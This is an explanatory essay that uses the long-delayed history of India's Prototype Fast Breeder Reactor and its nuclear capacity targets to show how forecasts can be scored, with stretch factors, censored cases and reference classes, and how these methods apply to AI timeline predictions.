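# India's Fast Breeder Reactor as a Track Record for AI Timeline Forecasts

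## What was planned, and how delay is measured

India planned its nuclear power programme in the 1950s around the fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes. Its first large breeder, the 500-megawatt Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor (PFBR) at Kalpakkam in Tamil Nadu, first sustained a chain reaction on 6 April 2026. Construction began in 2004 and was expected to finish in 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian fast breeder reactor*. The PFBR was therefore more than fifteen years behind its construction schedule, and it started about seventy years after the original plan. India's only earlier breeder, the small experimental Fast Breeder Test Reactor (FBTR) on the same site, dates from 1985.

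Researchers, companies and governments now publish predictions that AI will do a particular kind of work by a given year, such as 2030 or 2050. Nobody can check such a prediction before its date, but one way to judge it in the meantime is to look at how earlier predictions about large technologies turned out. India's breeder programme has a long record of them.

### How a breeder works

A reactor runs on fission, in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing heat and several more neutrons. If on average one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself, a state called criticality. Only fissile atoms can keep such a reaction going. Uranium-235, the fissile material found in nature, makes up just 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. But when a uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron,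 it becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239, which is fissile.

Ordinary reactors make some plutonium in this way, but not enough to replace the fissile atoms they burn. A breeder must make more than it burns. For each plutonium atom destroyed, one neutron must cause the next fission and another must convert an atom of uranium-238 to make up the loss. Some of the remaining neutrons leak out or are absorbed by the steel, and only those left after that can make extra plutonium. Slow neutrons leave almost none, because plutonium-239 releases only a little more than two new neutrons for each slow one it absorbs. For each fast one, the figure is closer to two and a half. Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues explain in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (2010) that no other combination of neutron speed and fissile material yields as many neutrons per fission. The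 "fast" in the name refers to these neutrons, not to the rate of breeding, which is slow.

Most power reactors use water both to carry off heat and to slow the neutrons. A fast reactor has to keep its neutrons fast, so it needs another coolant. It also needs more concentrated fuel, over 20 per cent fissile compared with 4 or 5 per cent in a standard water-cooled reactor, so its core is small for its power and the coolant must remove heat efficiently. Every demonstration breeder up to 2010 used liquid sodium. Sodium boils only at 883 °C, so the reactor can run at low pressure, while a pressurised-water reactor needs more than 150 atmospheres. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and only thin metal separates the sodium from the water in the steam generators. A "blanket" of uranium-238 surrounds the core, catches escaping neutrons and gradually turns into plutonium.

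Planners in several countries wanted breeders because they expected the number of reactors to double every decade and good uranium ore to run out. Uranium-238 is 140 times as abundant as uranium-235, and Nuclear Engineering International quotes Anil Kakodkar, a former head of India's Department of Atomic Energy (DAE), as saying that breeders can get 80 to 100 times more energy from the same uranium. Surplus plutonium from one breeder could also start up the next, so the fleet could grow on its own fuel. India has little uranium but a lot of thorium, so it added a thorium stage. Its three-stage programme goes from natural-uranium reactors to breeders that burn the plutonium from those reactors, and then to reactors that run on thorium.

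The expected uranium shortage did not arrive. Prospectors found far more uranium than the planners had imagined, and by 2010 world nuclear capacity was about a tenth of what forecasters had projected in the early 1970s. M. V. Ramana, who wrote the chapter on India for Cochran and colleagues, objected to the idea of a fixed national stock, since a higher price makes poorer ore worth mining. Ramana calculated that electricity from the PFBR would cost the same as electricity from India's existing type of reactor only if uranium cost $1,375 a kilogram, against the $200 assumed in the base case. These numbers come from critics of breeders, in a report of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms-control experts, though the report's contributor on Russia did not share its pessimism. The loss of urgency still matters when using this record later, because a project can fall behind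 when people stop needing it, even if its engineering goes well.

### Targets, forecasts and roadmaps

Only some of the dates that organisations publish are predictions. Some others are targets, which are dates or quantities an organisation commits itself to. India's government has a target of 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047, according to the Press Information Bureau's *A New Chapter in India's Nuclear Journey* (2026). An official can defend such a target to win budgets and keep contractors working, while privately expecting less.

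A forecast is a statement of what the speaker expects to happen. The Department of Atomic Energy (2025) made one in an August reply to parliament, giving March 2026 as the expected date for the PFBR's first chain reaction and December 2026 for full power, "as per the present progress". The first date was off by six days. The department gave no probability, so it is unclear how confident it was.

India's three stages form a roadmap, a dated sequence of milestones in which the later ones depend on the earlier ones. In August 2026 the government was still telling parliament that large-scale use of thorium would follow only after the country had enough breeders (*Parliament Question Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor*, 2026, reprinted by Aviation & Defence Universe). A delay to the breeders therefore also delays thorium, and a table that lists the two as separate failures counts one failure twice.

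Some forecasts depend on a condition, usually funding. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for fusion power that gave different dates for different budgets, and no date for the lowest. Someone who predicts a working plant in twenty years if the budget doubles has not been proved wrong when the budget shrinks. Forecasters often leave the condition unstated, which makes their forecasts hard to score later. The DAE asked for money for the PFBR in 1983 and first spent any in 1987–88, so a date that assumed prompt funding would have been four years too early even without any engineering delays.

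Treating a missed target as a failed forecast makes people seem worse at predicting than they are. It is just as easy to wrongly excuse a failed forecast, because an organisation can always say afterwards that the date was an aspiration. The best guide to whether a date was a forecast or a target is the wording used at the time, which is often vague.

### Which date counts

A reactor also has several milestone dates. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Terms in PRIS Reports*, a guide to its reactor database, defines the start of construction as the first major pour of concrete for the base of the reactor building. First criticality is when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. Grid connection is when the plant first supplies electricity to the network, and the agency considers it to be in operation from that day. Commercial operation begins later, after trial running,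 when the contractors hand the plant to its owner and it officially enters regular service. Fuel loading comes between construction and criticality, but in a fast reactor the chain reaction starts while the crew is still loading, as an official explained in The Week's *Nuclear regulator nod for fuel loading in PFBR at Kalpakkam* (2024).

Confusion between these milestones probably explains why people often say India commissioned the PFBR in 2024. In March 2023 the DAE said it expected commissioning in 2024, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials noted in *Another delay for India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor* (2025), and in March 2024 Prime Minister Narendra Modi attended a ceremony for the start of core loading. No fuel could have gone in that day, according to The Wire's *India's Fast Breeder Reactor Goes Critical* (2026), because the permission then in force covered only a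 single control and safety rod, which absorbs neutrons to hold the reaction down. The panel also dates fuel loading to March 2024, but the regulator's newsletter (AERB, 2024) describes control assemblies going in first and blanket assemblies after them. Fuel followed in October 2025. Even the chain reaction of April 2026 produced only about 80 kilowatts of heat, compared with 1,250 megawatts at full power, and the operators then shut the reactor down.

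Three accounts of the PFBR's original schedule give 2010 as the target, but they use different terms for what was due that year. World Nuclear News refers to "completion", Cochran and colleagues to the reactor being "commissioned", and the International Panel on Fissile Materials, in *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026), to the beginning of operation. The same ambiguity in builders' announcements is a recurring problem for the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, an independent survey that counts a reactor as started when it joins the grid.

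If the 2010 target meant first criticality, the reactor was a little over fifteen years late, counting from the end of that year. If it meant operation in the IAEA's sense, the delay was still growing after the reactor reached criticality in April 2026. DT Next's *BHAVINI seeks transmission line operation before PFBR deadline* reports that the operator planned to start feeding power to the grid in December 2026, which would make the delay about sixteen years. As of May 2026, the operator had not declared a date for commercial operation.

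A few extra months matter little after fifteen years, but they can matter a great deal over a short horizon. Cochran and colleagues list both dates for four other breeders, and the gap between first criticality and grid connection ran from six weeks at the Soviet BN-600 to ten months at Britain's Prototype Fast Reactor. With a ten-month gap, a forecast made a year ahead could be right for first criticality, while grid connection took nearly twice as long as predicted. AI forecasts have the same weakness. A laboratory can demonstrate an ability long before it sells a product, and workplaces may take years more to rely on it, so a prediction that AI "will do" a job by some year needs to specify a milestone before anyone can score it.

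### Slip and stretch factor

Slip is the time between the date first given for a milestone and the date the project reached it. It is easy to compute, but it takes no account of how far ahead the original promise looked. Five years' slip on a two-year job is a disaster, and on a forty-year programme it is respectable. The stretch factor corrects for this by dividing the actual wait by the predicted wait, both counted from the day of the prediction:

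stretch factor = (actual date − statement date) / (predicted date − statement date)

Suppose a ministry announces in 2000 that a bridge will open in 2010, and it opens in 2025. The slip is fifteen years. The stretch factor is the actual wait divided by the promised wait, (2025 − 2000) / (2010 − 2000), or 2.5. A value below 1 means the bridge opened early. Had it opened in 2005, the factor would have been 0.5. Now suppose that in 2020, with the bridge still unfinished, the ministry promised it for 2022. The slip from that date is only three years, but the stretch factor is 5/2, which is again 2.5. The ministry's error in years had shrunk, but its forecast was just as optimistic in proportion to the wait it promised.

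A project promised in one month and finished a month late has a ratio of actual to predicted time of 2, so many last-minute announcements can outweigh the long-range predictions that matter more here. Averaging the ratios can also mislead. If one project takes twice as long as predicted and another takes half as long, the two predictions are equally wrong in proportion, but the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which wrongly suggests a tendency to run late. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1.

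Some projects never reach the milestone. Statisticians call a case censored when they know only that the wait exceeded a certain length. In 2008 the DAE planned to have five more fast breeders running by 2020, according to *India's PFBR attains criticality at last* (Nuclear News, 2026). None has been built, though preparatory work has begun on two. Eighteen years have passed on a twelve-year plan, so the stretch factor is at least 1.5 and rises every month. An analyst who leaves out such cases because they have no final date keeps only the finished projects and gets a stretch factor that is too low. Cancelled projects are harder to handle, because some were hopelessly behind schedule when they ended, while others had lost their purpose, and no one can know when those would have finished.

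### The outside view

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they know that similar projects overran. Kahneman's favourite example came from a team he belonged to in Israel, which was writing a school textbook and expected to need about two more years. He asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as the others', recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team continued anyway and took eight years to finish.

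The two-year estimate came from the inside view, in which the members extrapolated from the chapters they had written. The expert's recollection supplied the outside view, which starts from the record of similar cases. The comparable teams formed the reference class, the set of past cases chosen for comparison. Their results gave a base rate, a measure of how often or by how much something happened in that class. The 40 per cent that gave up are the censored cases. Without them, the base rate would have covered how long the work takes but left out the considerable chance of never finishing it.

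Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large building projects, turned this into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The planner collects comparable past projects, works out the distribution of their overruns, and raises the new estimate according to how much risk the client will accept. A client who accepts a one-in-five chance of exceeding the budget adds enough to cover the overruns seen in four-fifths of the past projects.

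The weak point is the choice of reference class. The PFBR is an Indian nuclear project, a sodium-cooled breeder, a large public construction job and a first-of-its-kind machine, and each description leads to a different set of comparable projects and possibly a different base rate. A narrow class contains few cases, while a wider one adds cases that resemble the PFBR less.

The difficulty is greater for AI. An AI timeline is usually a probability distribution over the years in which AI might reach a stated capability. Suppose energy plans typically took twice as long as promised. Doubling the wait to the middle year of an AI forecast, from ten years to twenty or from thirty to sixty, would assume that AI forecasters, many of whom aren't building anything, make the same error as people with reactors to finish and budgets to defend. It would also assume that the proportion holds as well over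 thirty years as over ten. The record might instead justify widening the distribution in both directions without moving its middle, particularly if some technologies arrived well before their forecast dates. Whether the record supports any correction to a ten-year or thirty-year AI forecast, and in which direction, depends on the cases.

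## Bhabha's three-stage plan and India's nuclear capacity targets

The physicist Homi J. Bhabha, who founded India's nuclear programme, presented the three-stage plan in November 1954 at a conference that Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru attended. The government formally adopted it four years later. Bhabha estimated that India had more than 500,000 tons of readily extractable thorium and less than a tenth as much known uranium. He concluded that a long-lasting nuclear programme would have to run on thorium, using uranium only to get started.

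Bhabha saw no real alternative to nuclear power. Much of India's energy came from burning wood and cattle dung, and he told a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955 that all the country's rivers, fully harnessed, could supply only about a seventh as much energy as the dung (*India's Power*, Papers Past). In *A study of the contribution of atomic energy to a power programme*, a paper for the second Geneva conference, Bhabha and Prasad (1959) argued that breeders would let India build a large programme of its own despite having little uranium. François Perrin, the head of the French Atomic Energy Commission, had described almost the same sequence for France in October 1954, ending with thorium from Madagascar (Ramana, 2016, *A fast reactor at any cost*).

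### What each stage supplies

The first stage uses heavy-water reactors. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so these reactors can run on natural uranium, and India did not need to enrich its fuel. A reprocessing plant separates the plutonium from their used fuel to make the first cores of the second-stage breeders. Thorium comes last because it is not fissile. A thorium nucleus has to capture a neutron and then decay into uranium-233, which can sustain a chain reaction. Once India had enough breeders, it would put thorium in their blankets, and the resulting uranium-233 would fuel the third-stage reactors.

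A breeder blanket filled with thorium produces no plutonium, and a fleet of reactors running on thorium and uranium-233 would grow only slowly, as Cochran and colleagues note. The planners therefore wanted to expand the breeder fleet before switching to thorium. Later versions of the plan set the switch at about 50,000 MW of nuclear capacity.

A rough calculation shows how much plutonium the second stage needs from the first. The PFBR's first core takes 1.9 tonnes, and each year's refuelling takes about one tonne more. Frontline's *Fuel crisis* (2009) reports that Indian heavy-water reactors get about 6,000 megawatt-days of heat from a tonne of uranium, so 1,000 MW of them discharges about 140 tonnes of used fuel a year. Ramana's reprocessing costs imply about 3.7 grams of plutonium in each kilogram of that fuel, or about half a tonne a year. At that rate 1,000 MW, roughly what India had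 in 1987, would take nearly four years to supply one PFBR core, and nearly ten to supply the core and its first three refuellings. A fleet of 10,000 MW could supply all of that in one year. India had enough used fuel in store to start one breeder, but not the dozens it needed before it could move on to thorium.

### Targets and outcomes

The best record of the early targets is the Public Accounts Committee's *Madras Atomic Power Project* (1989), a parliamentary inquiry into a delayed reactor project. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the policy body above the DAE, suggested 600 MW by 1970–71, 3,000 by 1975–76 and 8,000 by 1980–81. In 1962 Bhabha made a much larger forecast for 1987, of 18,000 to 20,000 MW according to the Research Unit for Political Economy (2010) and 20,000 to 25,000 according to other accounts. In 1968 the commission cut its nearer target by two-thirds, to 2,700 MW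 by 1978–79, but by 1969 it was predicting 43,500 MW by 2000.

The DAE tried again in 1984 with the Nuclear Power Profile, a plan for 10,000 MW by 2000. The target was cut to 5,700 MW in 1990 and to 3,720 MW in 1994, according to Ramachandran's *Thwarted nuclear ambitions*. A target of 20,000 MW by 2020 dates from 1997, according to *Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (2008), an audit of the uranium supply by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India. The Standing Committee on Energy's *Nuclear Power Generation* (2002) lists the steps toward it. In 2009 the state-owned Nuclear Power Corporation said it was aiming for 60,000 MW by 2032, and the figure rose to 63,000 MW in 2011, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *Nuclear Power in India*. The current target, for 2047, dates from 2025.

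| Year stated | Capacity planned (MW) | Due | Capacity reached (MW) | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 600 | 1970–71 | 420 | 70% |
| 1954 | 3,000 | 1975–76 | 640 | 21% |
| 1954 | 8,000 | 1980–81 | 640 | 8% |
| 1962 | 18,000–25,000 | 1987 | about 1,000 | 4–6% |
| 1968 | 2,700 | 1978–79 | 640 | 24% |
| 1969 | 43,500 | 2000 | 2,720 | 6% |
| 1984 | 10,000 | 2000 | 2,720 | 27% |
| 1990 | 5,700 | 2000 | 2,720 | 48% |
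| 1994 | 3,720 | 2000 | 2,720 | 73% |
| 1997 | 20,000 | 2020 | 6,780 | 34% |
| 2001 | 4,020 | March 2007 | 3,900 | 97% |
| 2001 | 9,935 | March 2012 | 4,780 | 48% |
| 2011 | 63,000 | 2032 | 8,780 in 2025 | 14% so far |
| 2025 | 100,000 | 2047 | 8,780 in 2025 | 9% so far |

Some of the outcomes depend on which reactors are counted and how they are rated. A second reactor in Rajasthan entered commercial operation on 1 April 1981, the day after the 1980–81 financial year ended. Including it would raise the 8 per cent figure to 11 per cent. Capacity figures for 1987 range from about 950 to 1,330 MW, partly because India lowered the official ratings of several reactors.

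The errors in the three 1954 figures grew with the time horizon. The same happened with the 2001 plan, whose five-year figure was almost exactly right because it consisted of reactors already under construction. These percentages understate the shortfall in new construction, since existing reactors count towards a target whether or not India builds anything new. India added 1,180 of the 1,300 MW it planned for the five years to March 2007, and 880 of the 5,915 MW it planned for the next five.

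Each revision of the 1984 profile cut the target closer to the eventual 2,720 MW. The share of the target achieved therefore rises from 27 per cent for the original version to 73 per cent for the last, entirely because the target fell. Scoring only the last version would make the planners look fairly reliable.

Most of these numbers are targets in the sense used earlier, and an ambitious department might be expected to set them high. But the Public Accounts Committee labels only one early figure a forecast, and it came from a separate body. In 1965 the Energy Survey Committee expected 5,000 MW by 1980–81, nearly eight times the actual capacity.

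The delay looks less extreme in years than in megawatts. India was supposed to reach 8,000 MW in about 27 years and took 70, passing it in 2024, which is a stretch factor of 2.6. It planned to reach 10,000 MW in 16 years but was still short in 2025, after 41 years, so that stretch factor is also about 2.6 and rising. To reach 100,000 MW by 2047, capacity would have to grow by almost 12 per cent a year from its 2025 level, compared with about 5 per cent a year between 2000 and 2025.

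Bhabha's predictions about the technology itself varied in accuracy. More than a year before the bombing of Hiroshima, he expected nuclear electricity in "a couple of decades from now", a remark that Sethna quotes with pride in *India's Atomic Energy Programme*. The Soviet Union had a small nuclear plant running within about ten years, half the time he predicted. India's first power reactors, at Tarapur near Mumbai, entered commercial operation in 1969, about five years later than he predicted.

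Bhabha, president of the 1955 Geneva conference, predicted there that by 1975 people would be making useful electricity from controlled fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the hydrogen bomb. TIME's *The Atomic Future* reported that some scientists there thought this highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted it was conservative. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, replied that fusion was a long-range project and that uranium would remain the standard fuel for some time, barring an unforeseen breakthrough. By 2025, 70 years after Bhabha's 20-year forecast, no fusion plant was supplying a grid, so the stretch factor is at least 3.5. The two predictions started from very different positions, since physicists had already run a fission reactor by 1944, whereas in 1955 only an exploding atomic bomb had ever produced enough heat to set off fusion.

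### How breeders carried the projections

The DAE estimated that India's uranium could fuel only about 10,000 MW of heavy-water reactors for forty years, so any much larger programme would have to rely on imports or breeding. India Environment Portal's *No plutonium to go on* reports that Kakodkar, who then headed the DAE, proposed four more breeders between 2010 and 2020 and said that commissioning them would "not be a big deal". The DAE projected 275 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) of nuclear capacity by 2052, including 260 GW from breeders running on metal fuel.

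Numbers like these depend on the doubling time, the time a breeder needs to produce enough surplus plutonium to start another one like itself:

doubling time = plutonium tied up per reactor / surplus plutonium per reactor per year

A breeder ties up more plutonium than its core holds, because other plutonium must keep it running while used fuel cools, is reprocessed and is made into new fuel elements. Suppose a 500-megawatt breeder has two tonnes in its core, needs one tonne a year for refuelling and, purely for illustration, produces a surplus of a quarter of a tonne a year. If fuel spends one year outside the reactor, the total tied up is three tonnes and the doubling time is twelve years. With three years outside, these rise to five tonnes and twenty years. The DAE assumed one year. It also planned to switch from oxide to metal fuel by 2020, because metal-fuelled breeders can produce a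 larger surplus.

Ramana and Suchitra (2009), in *Slow and stunted*, checked whether there would be enough plutonium for the DAE's projection. The projection needed 6 GW of metal-fuelled breeders by 2022, and their first cores alone would take about 22 tonnes of fissile plutonium, or 3.7 tonnes per gigawatt. At the time, the DAE did not have enough capacity to reprocess the used fuel from its heavy-water reactors. Ramana and Suchitra nevertheless assumed the plutonium would be available and projected the fleet forward from there.

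Ramana and Suchitra found that the DAE had left out a lag. Plutonium that goes into a new breeder returns with a surplus only about three years later, even if it spends just one of those years outside the reactor. The DAE expected 199 GW of breeders by 2052 from plutonium that originated in its heavy-water fleet. To grow from 6 to 199 GW in thirty years, the breeder fleet would have to expand by about 12 per cent a year. In the first three years it would go from 6 to about 8.5 GW. The new cores would need some 9 tonnes of plutonium before any of the original 22 tonnes came back, and the reactors would also need refuelling. By their calculation, the stock of plutonium would fall by about 40 tonnes in the first ten years, taking it below zero.

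When they let the fleet grow only as fast as the plutonium supply allowed, the projected capacity fell from 199 GW to 78 GW. It fell to 34 GW when they assumed that fuel spends three years outside the reactor, which Ramana considers more realistic. A fleet starting at 6 GW in 2022 would reach these three totals by doubling every six, eight and twelve years, respectively. Doubling every six years instead of twelve makes the fleet nearly six times larger after thirty years.

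A faster fuel cycle would raise the lower figure. The DAE also began to count on plutonium from imported light-water reactors, which these totals exclude. But omitting the lag is still an accounting error, and even the corrected totals are optimistic because they assume that only the plutonium supply limits construction. The projection also started from metal-fuelled power breeders in 2022, when India had none.

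### Explanations for the shortfall

The DAE has often blamed its slow growth on foreign restrictions, and in 2001 it was still citing controls on technology and equipment. The restrictions tightened after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and they did real damage. Canada, which had supplied the design for India's heavy-water reactors, withdrew, and Indian engineers had to finish the second Rajasthan unit largely on their own. But the largest cut to the 1954 figures came in 1968, six years before the test, and in 1970 Vikram Sarabhai, Bhabha's successor, admitted that "the programme has slipped badly in relation to targets". The Research Unit for Political Economy also objects that the DAE announced its next big target in 1984, after ten years under the restrictions.

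The DAE gave the Public Accounts Committee a plainer explanation. It had assumed that a plant took five years to set up, which "proved to be difficult to achieve in practice". Indian manufacturers could not yet weld to nuclear standards, and the department conceded that its expectations had been "unduly optimistic". The committee found that the DAE had based the Madras schedule on the Rajasthan plant's, although the site and manufacturing methods were different. It also found that the DAE had discovered problems in the subsoil only when digging began. The government sanctioned the two Narora reactors in 1974, and they entered commercial operation in 1991 and 1992.

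The committee also examined the department's claim that it had been short of money. From the fourth five-year plan, which began around 1970, until 1987–88, the DAE spent less on nuclear power than the government had allotted. The DAE replied that slow construction and manufacture, along with delays in environmental clearance, had held down its spending, but that a shortage of funds had hurt the 1984 profile. It had wanted to start eighteen reactors between 1985 and 1990, but the original allocation allowed full approval for only four and partial approval for two.

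A shortage of money explains more of what happened in the 1990s. The government had approved the profile only "in principle", according to a minister's answer in the Lok Sabha (1985), the lower house of parliament. For the five-year plan that began in 1992, the DAE asked for 14,400 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), according to the Standing Committee on Energy's *Nuclear Power Programme* (1995). The government approved 4,119 crore, of which 617 crore came from the budget, and left the Nuclear Power Corporation to borrow or earn the rest. Reviews after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also slowed approvals. In December 1999 the minister Vasundhara Raje told parliament that there had been "no sluggishness" in building the reactors and blamed financial constraints, according to the Lok Sabha's *Power Production* (1999).

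The profile therefore resembles a forecast conditional on funding that fell short. This only partly excuses it, because the DAE was slow to revise it. In November 1989 a DAE-appointed committee reported that the 2000 target was still achievable, although the government had by then sanctioned only four of the twenty reactors in the updated plan. Nine months later the DAE cut the target to 5,700 MW.

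The national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, made a related criticism in 1999. According to Ramachandran, the auditor found that the programme needed about 15,000 crore rupees up to 1997–98 and got 2,617 crore from the government. The Nuclear Power Corporation spent twice what it received, borrowing at 12 to 17 per cent, and ordered equipment for ten reactors before civil works had begun on any of them. Equipment worth 1,070 crore rupees lay unused, and some of it was deteriorating. The auditor argued that at least some of the power would have been delivered if the corporation had matched the number of reactors to the money.

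Y. S. R. Prasad, the corporation's chairman, answered that a company plans on the funding its government has committed to, and that ordering early was meant to shorten construction. Ramachandran mostly sided with the corporation, suggesting that the auditor had blamed it because auditors cannot question how much a government allocates. The auditor and the corporation can both be right, since the government underfunded the programme and the corporation kept buying as though it were fully funded.

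By the time of the auditor's 2008 report, uranium had replaced money as the main constraint. The DAE had postponed its target of 10,000 MW of heavy-water reactors from 2000 to 2020, but it drew up a roadmap only in 2001, and that roadmap did not secure enough uranium. Opening a mine takes ten to fifteen years from the start of exploration. In August 2000 a DAE committee warned of a shortage from 2003–04. The DAE still obtained approval for four more reactors, at 6,354 crore rupees, without clearly telling the Cabinet that they would lack fuel. The average output of heavy-water reactors fell from 80 per cent of capacity in 2002–03 to 50 per cent in 2007–08.

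The DAE replied that its uranium stocks had been satisfactory until 2000, that a mine at Domiasiat in the north-east was on the way, and that it had deliberately kept building reactors so that engineers and manufacturers would not lose their skills. The last reason has some merit, because Indian industry had taken a long time to acquire those skills. The Domiasiat mine was a weaker defence, because geologists had finished exploring the deposit in 1992 and the project still had no financial approval in 2008. According to Frontline, Kakodkar conceded in 2007 that the shortage would not have arisen if the department had pursued its mines in the spirit in which Bhabha began the first one. The shortage also slowed the supply of plutonium for the breeders, because reactors running at half power make only about half as much.

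## The two breeder reactors at Kalpakkam

India has built two breeders, both at Kalpakkam, about 70 km from Chennai. The three-stage plan depended on breeders from the beginning, but even conceptual studies of one started only in the early 1960s. In 1965 a new fast-reactor section at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre began designing a 10-megawatt experimental reactor, but it seems to have abandoned the design. Under a 1969 agreement with France, Cochran and colleagues write, the DAE instead obtained the design of Rapsodie, a French test breeder that had started up two years earlier, and the steam generator design of the larger Phénix. About thirty Indian engineers and scientists trained at Cadarache, in France, and later formed the nucleus of the research centre at Kalpakkam that is now the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research (IGCAR).

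### The test reactor

The DAE approved a budget for the FBTR in September 1971 and expected to commission it by 1976. The reactor first went critical in October 1985, nine years late, even though the DAE had a working French reactor to copy. According to Ramana, it cost more than three times the first estimate. The steam generator, which the plant needed to make electricity, began operating only in 1993, seventeen years late. The reactor did not reach its rated power of 40 megawatts of heat until March 2022, forty-six years late.

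Accidents took up some of the time after 1985. In May 1987 the operators were moving a fuel assembly from the core to the edge of the reactor. A protective circuit on the rotating plug that positions the assemblies had failed, and someone bypassed it. The plug then turned while a foot of the assembly was still sticking into the core. This bent the assembly and the heads of 28 others, and the attempts to free it bent a sturdy guide tube by 32 cm. Engineers had to cut the tube in two by remote control without letting any metal chips fall into the core. They also had to use a periscope to look for damaged assemblies, drain part of the sodium and pull the assemblies out with purpose-built grippers. The reactor restarted in May 1989.

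The second accident was a sodium leak in September 2002, which Cochran and colleagues trace to badly made valves. About 75 kg spilled and solidified on the floor of a sealed cabin. Workers waited ten days for the radioactivity to fall before approaching it, and even then the dose rate near the spill reached 900 millisieverts an hour. The cabin normally held nitrogen to keep sodium from burning. When the crew replaced the nitrogen with air so that people could breathe, the spilled sodium caught fire, and the powder used to put out the fires filled the cabin with dust. The crew then restored the nitrogen, and workers went in wearing masks fed by air tubes. The cleanup took three months.

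In its first twenty years the FBTR ran for about 36,000 hours, a fifth of the time available, and it took fifteen years to achieve a continuous run of just over fifty days at what then counted as full power. IGCAR nevertheless regards the reactor as a successful demonstration. A test reactor doesn't have to run like a power station, so the low hours are weaker evidence than the repair times, which would worry the owner of any sodium-cooled plant. The FBTR is still in use, and in June 2026 it began supplying heat to a hydrogen production plant, according to World Nuclear News' *India inaugurates nuclear-powered hydrogen production facility* (2026).

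### Twenty-five years before the first concrete

The DAE began planning the PFBR before it had results from the FBTR. The PFBR's planned electrical output was nearly 120 times the highest the FBTR had reached by 2016. The DAE set up a steering group in 1979, received its report in 1980 and had a first design in 1983. In 1990 the trade journal *Nucleonics Week* reported that the government had approved the preliminary design and that the reactor would be on line by 2000. Safety assessments of the design started in 1997, which left three years to complete them and build the reactor.

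By then the DAE needed a new date, and *Problems with the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor* (2021), an essay by Ramana and Sharma in The India Forum, describes what followed. In 1999 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told the International Atomic Energy Agency that construction should begin in 2001. A year later the head of IGCAR's reactor group narrowed this to April 2001 and expected the work to take eight years. The government did not approve the reactor until September 2003. A month later the DAE set up a company, Bharatiya Nabhikiya Vidyut Nigam Limited (BHAVINI), to build and run it. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh unveiled a foundation stone in October 2004.

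The approval set completion for September 2010, seven years later. Construction started a year after the approval, which left just under six years for a job that IGCAR had estimated would take eight. Nobody in India had built another breeder in the meantime, so it is hard to see what justified the shorter estimate. In 2005 IGCAR's director announced that the project would finish eighteen months early and that four more breeders would follow by 2020.

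According to Ramana and Sharma, the milestone due in 2010 was first criticality, with commercial operation to follow in 2011.

### The completion date that stayed a year or two away

The next official statement that Ramana and Sharma list, from February 2010, was the first of many postponements. The table gives the statements that named a date, up to late 2026. "Minister" is the minister of state who answers for the DAE in parliament, and 2012–13 means the financial year ending in March 2013. Where an official named only a year, the months are counted to the end of that year, which is the most generous reading.

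| Date of statement | Speaker | Milestone | Date promised | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | DAE official | Commissioning | 2011 | 22 |
| October 2010 | IGCAR director | Commissioning | September 2011 | 11 |
| March 2011 | Minister | Commissioning | 2012–13 | 24 |
| November 2011 | DAE official | Commissioning | End of 2012 | 13 |
| March 2012 | Minister | Commissioning | 2014–15 | 36 |
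| April 2012 | Government approval | Completion | September 2014 | 29 |
| August 2014 | Minister | First criticality | September 2014 | 1 |
| February 2015 | BHAVINI chairman | First criticality | June or July 2015 | 5 |
| October 2016 | Atomic Energy Commission chairman | Commissioning | 2017 | 14 |
| February 2017 | Minister | Full operation | October 2017 | 8 |
| April 2017 | DAE | Commissioning | Mid-2018 | 14 |
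| December 2017 | IGCAR director | Commissioning | February 2018 | 2 |
| March 2018 | IGCAR director | First criticality | Late 2018 or early 2019 | 12 |
| September 2018 | Atomic Energy Commission chairman | First criticality | 2019 | 15 |
| February 2019 | Minister | First criticality | 2020 | 22 |
| March 2020 | Minister | Commissioning | December 2021 | 21 |
| September 2020 | Official update | Commissioning | October 2022 | 25 |
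| March 2023 | DAE | Commissioning | 2024 | 21 |
| December 2024 | Government | Commissioning | End of 2025 | 12 |
| April 2025 | DAE | First criticality | March 2026 | 11 |
| August 2025 | DAE | First criticality | March 2026 | 7 |
| October 2025 | Atomic Energy Commission chairman | First criticality | April 2026 | 6 |
| May 2026 | BHAVINI | First power to the grid | December 2026 | 7 |
| 2026, after April | Minister | Commissioning | March 2027 | Under 12 |

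Most of the rows up to 2020 come from Ramana and Sharma. The April 2012 approval is from the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report No. 21 of 2015 (Volume I)* (2015), and the April 2017 date is from Nuclear Engineering International (2017). The 2023 and 2024 rows are from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, and the April 2025 row is from Business Standard's *India's 1st prototype fast-breeder reactor to be commissioned by Sept 2026* (2025). The October 2025 row is from DT Next's *Fuel loading at Kalpakkam reactor begins*, the May 2026 row is from DT Next (2026), and the last row is from a parliamentary answer reprinted by Aviation Defence Universe (2026).

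The first twenty rows cover statements made from February 2010 to April 2025. The median promised date was fourteen months away, and fourteen of the twenty were between 11 and 25 months away. The gap did not shrink as the project aged, with a median of about thirteen and a half months for the first ten statements and fourteen and a half for the last ten. For those fifteen years, an official's date for the PFBR carried almost no information about when it would start.

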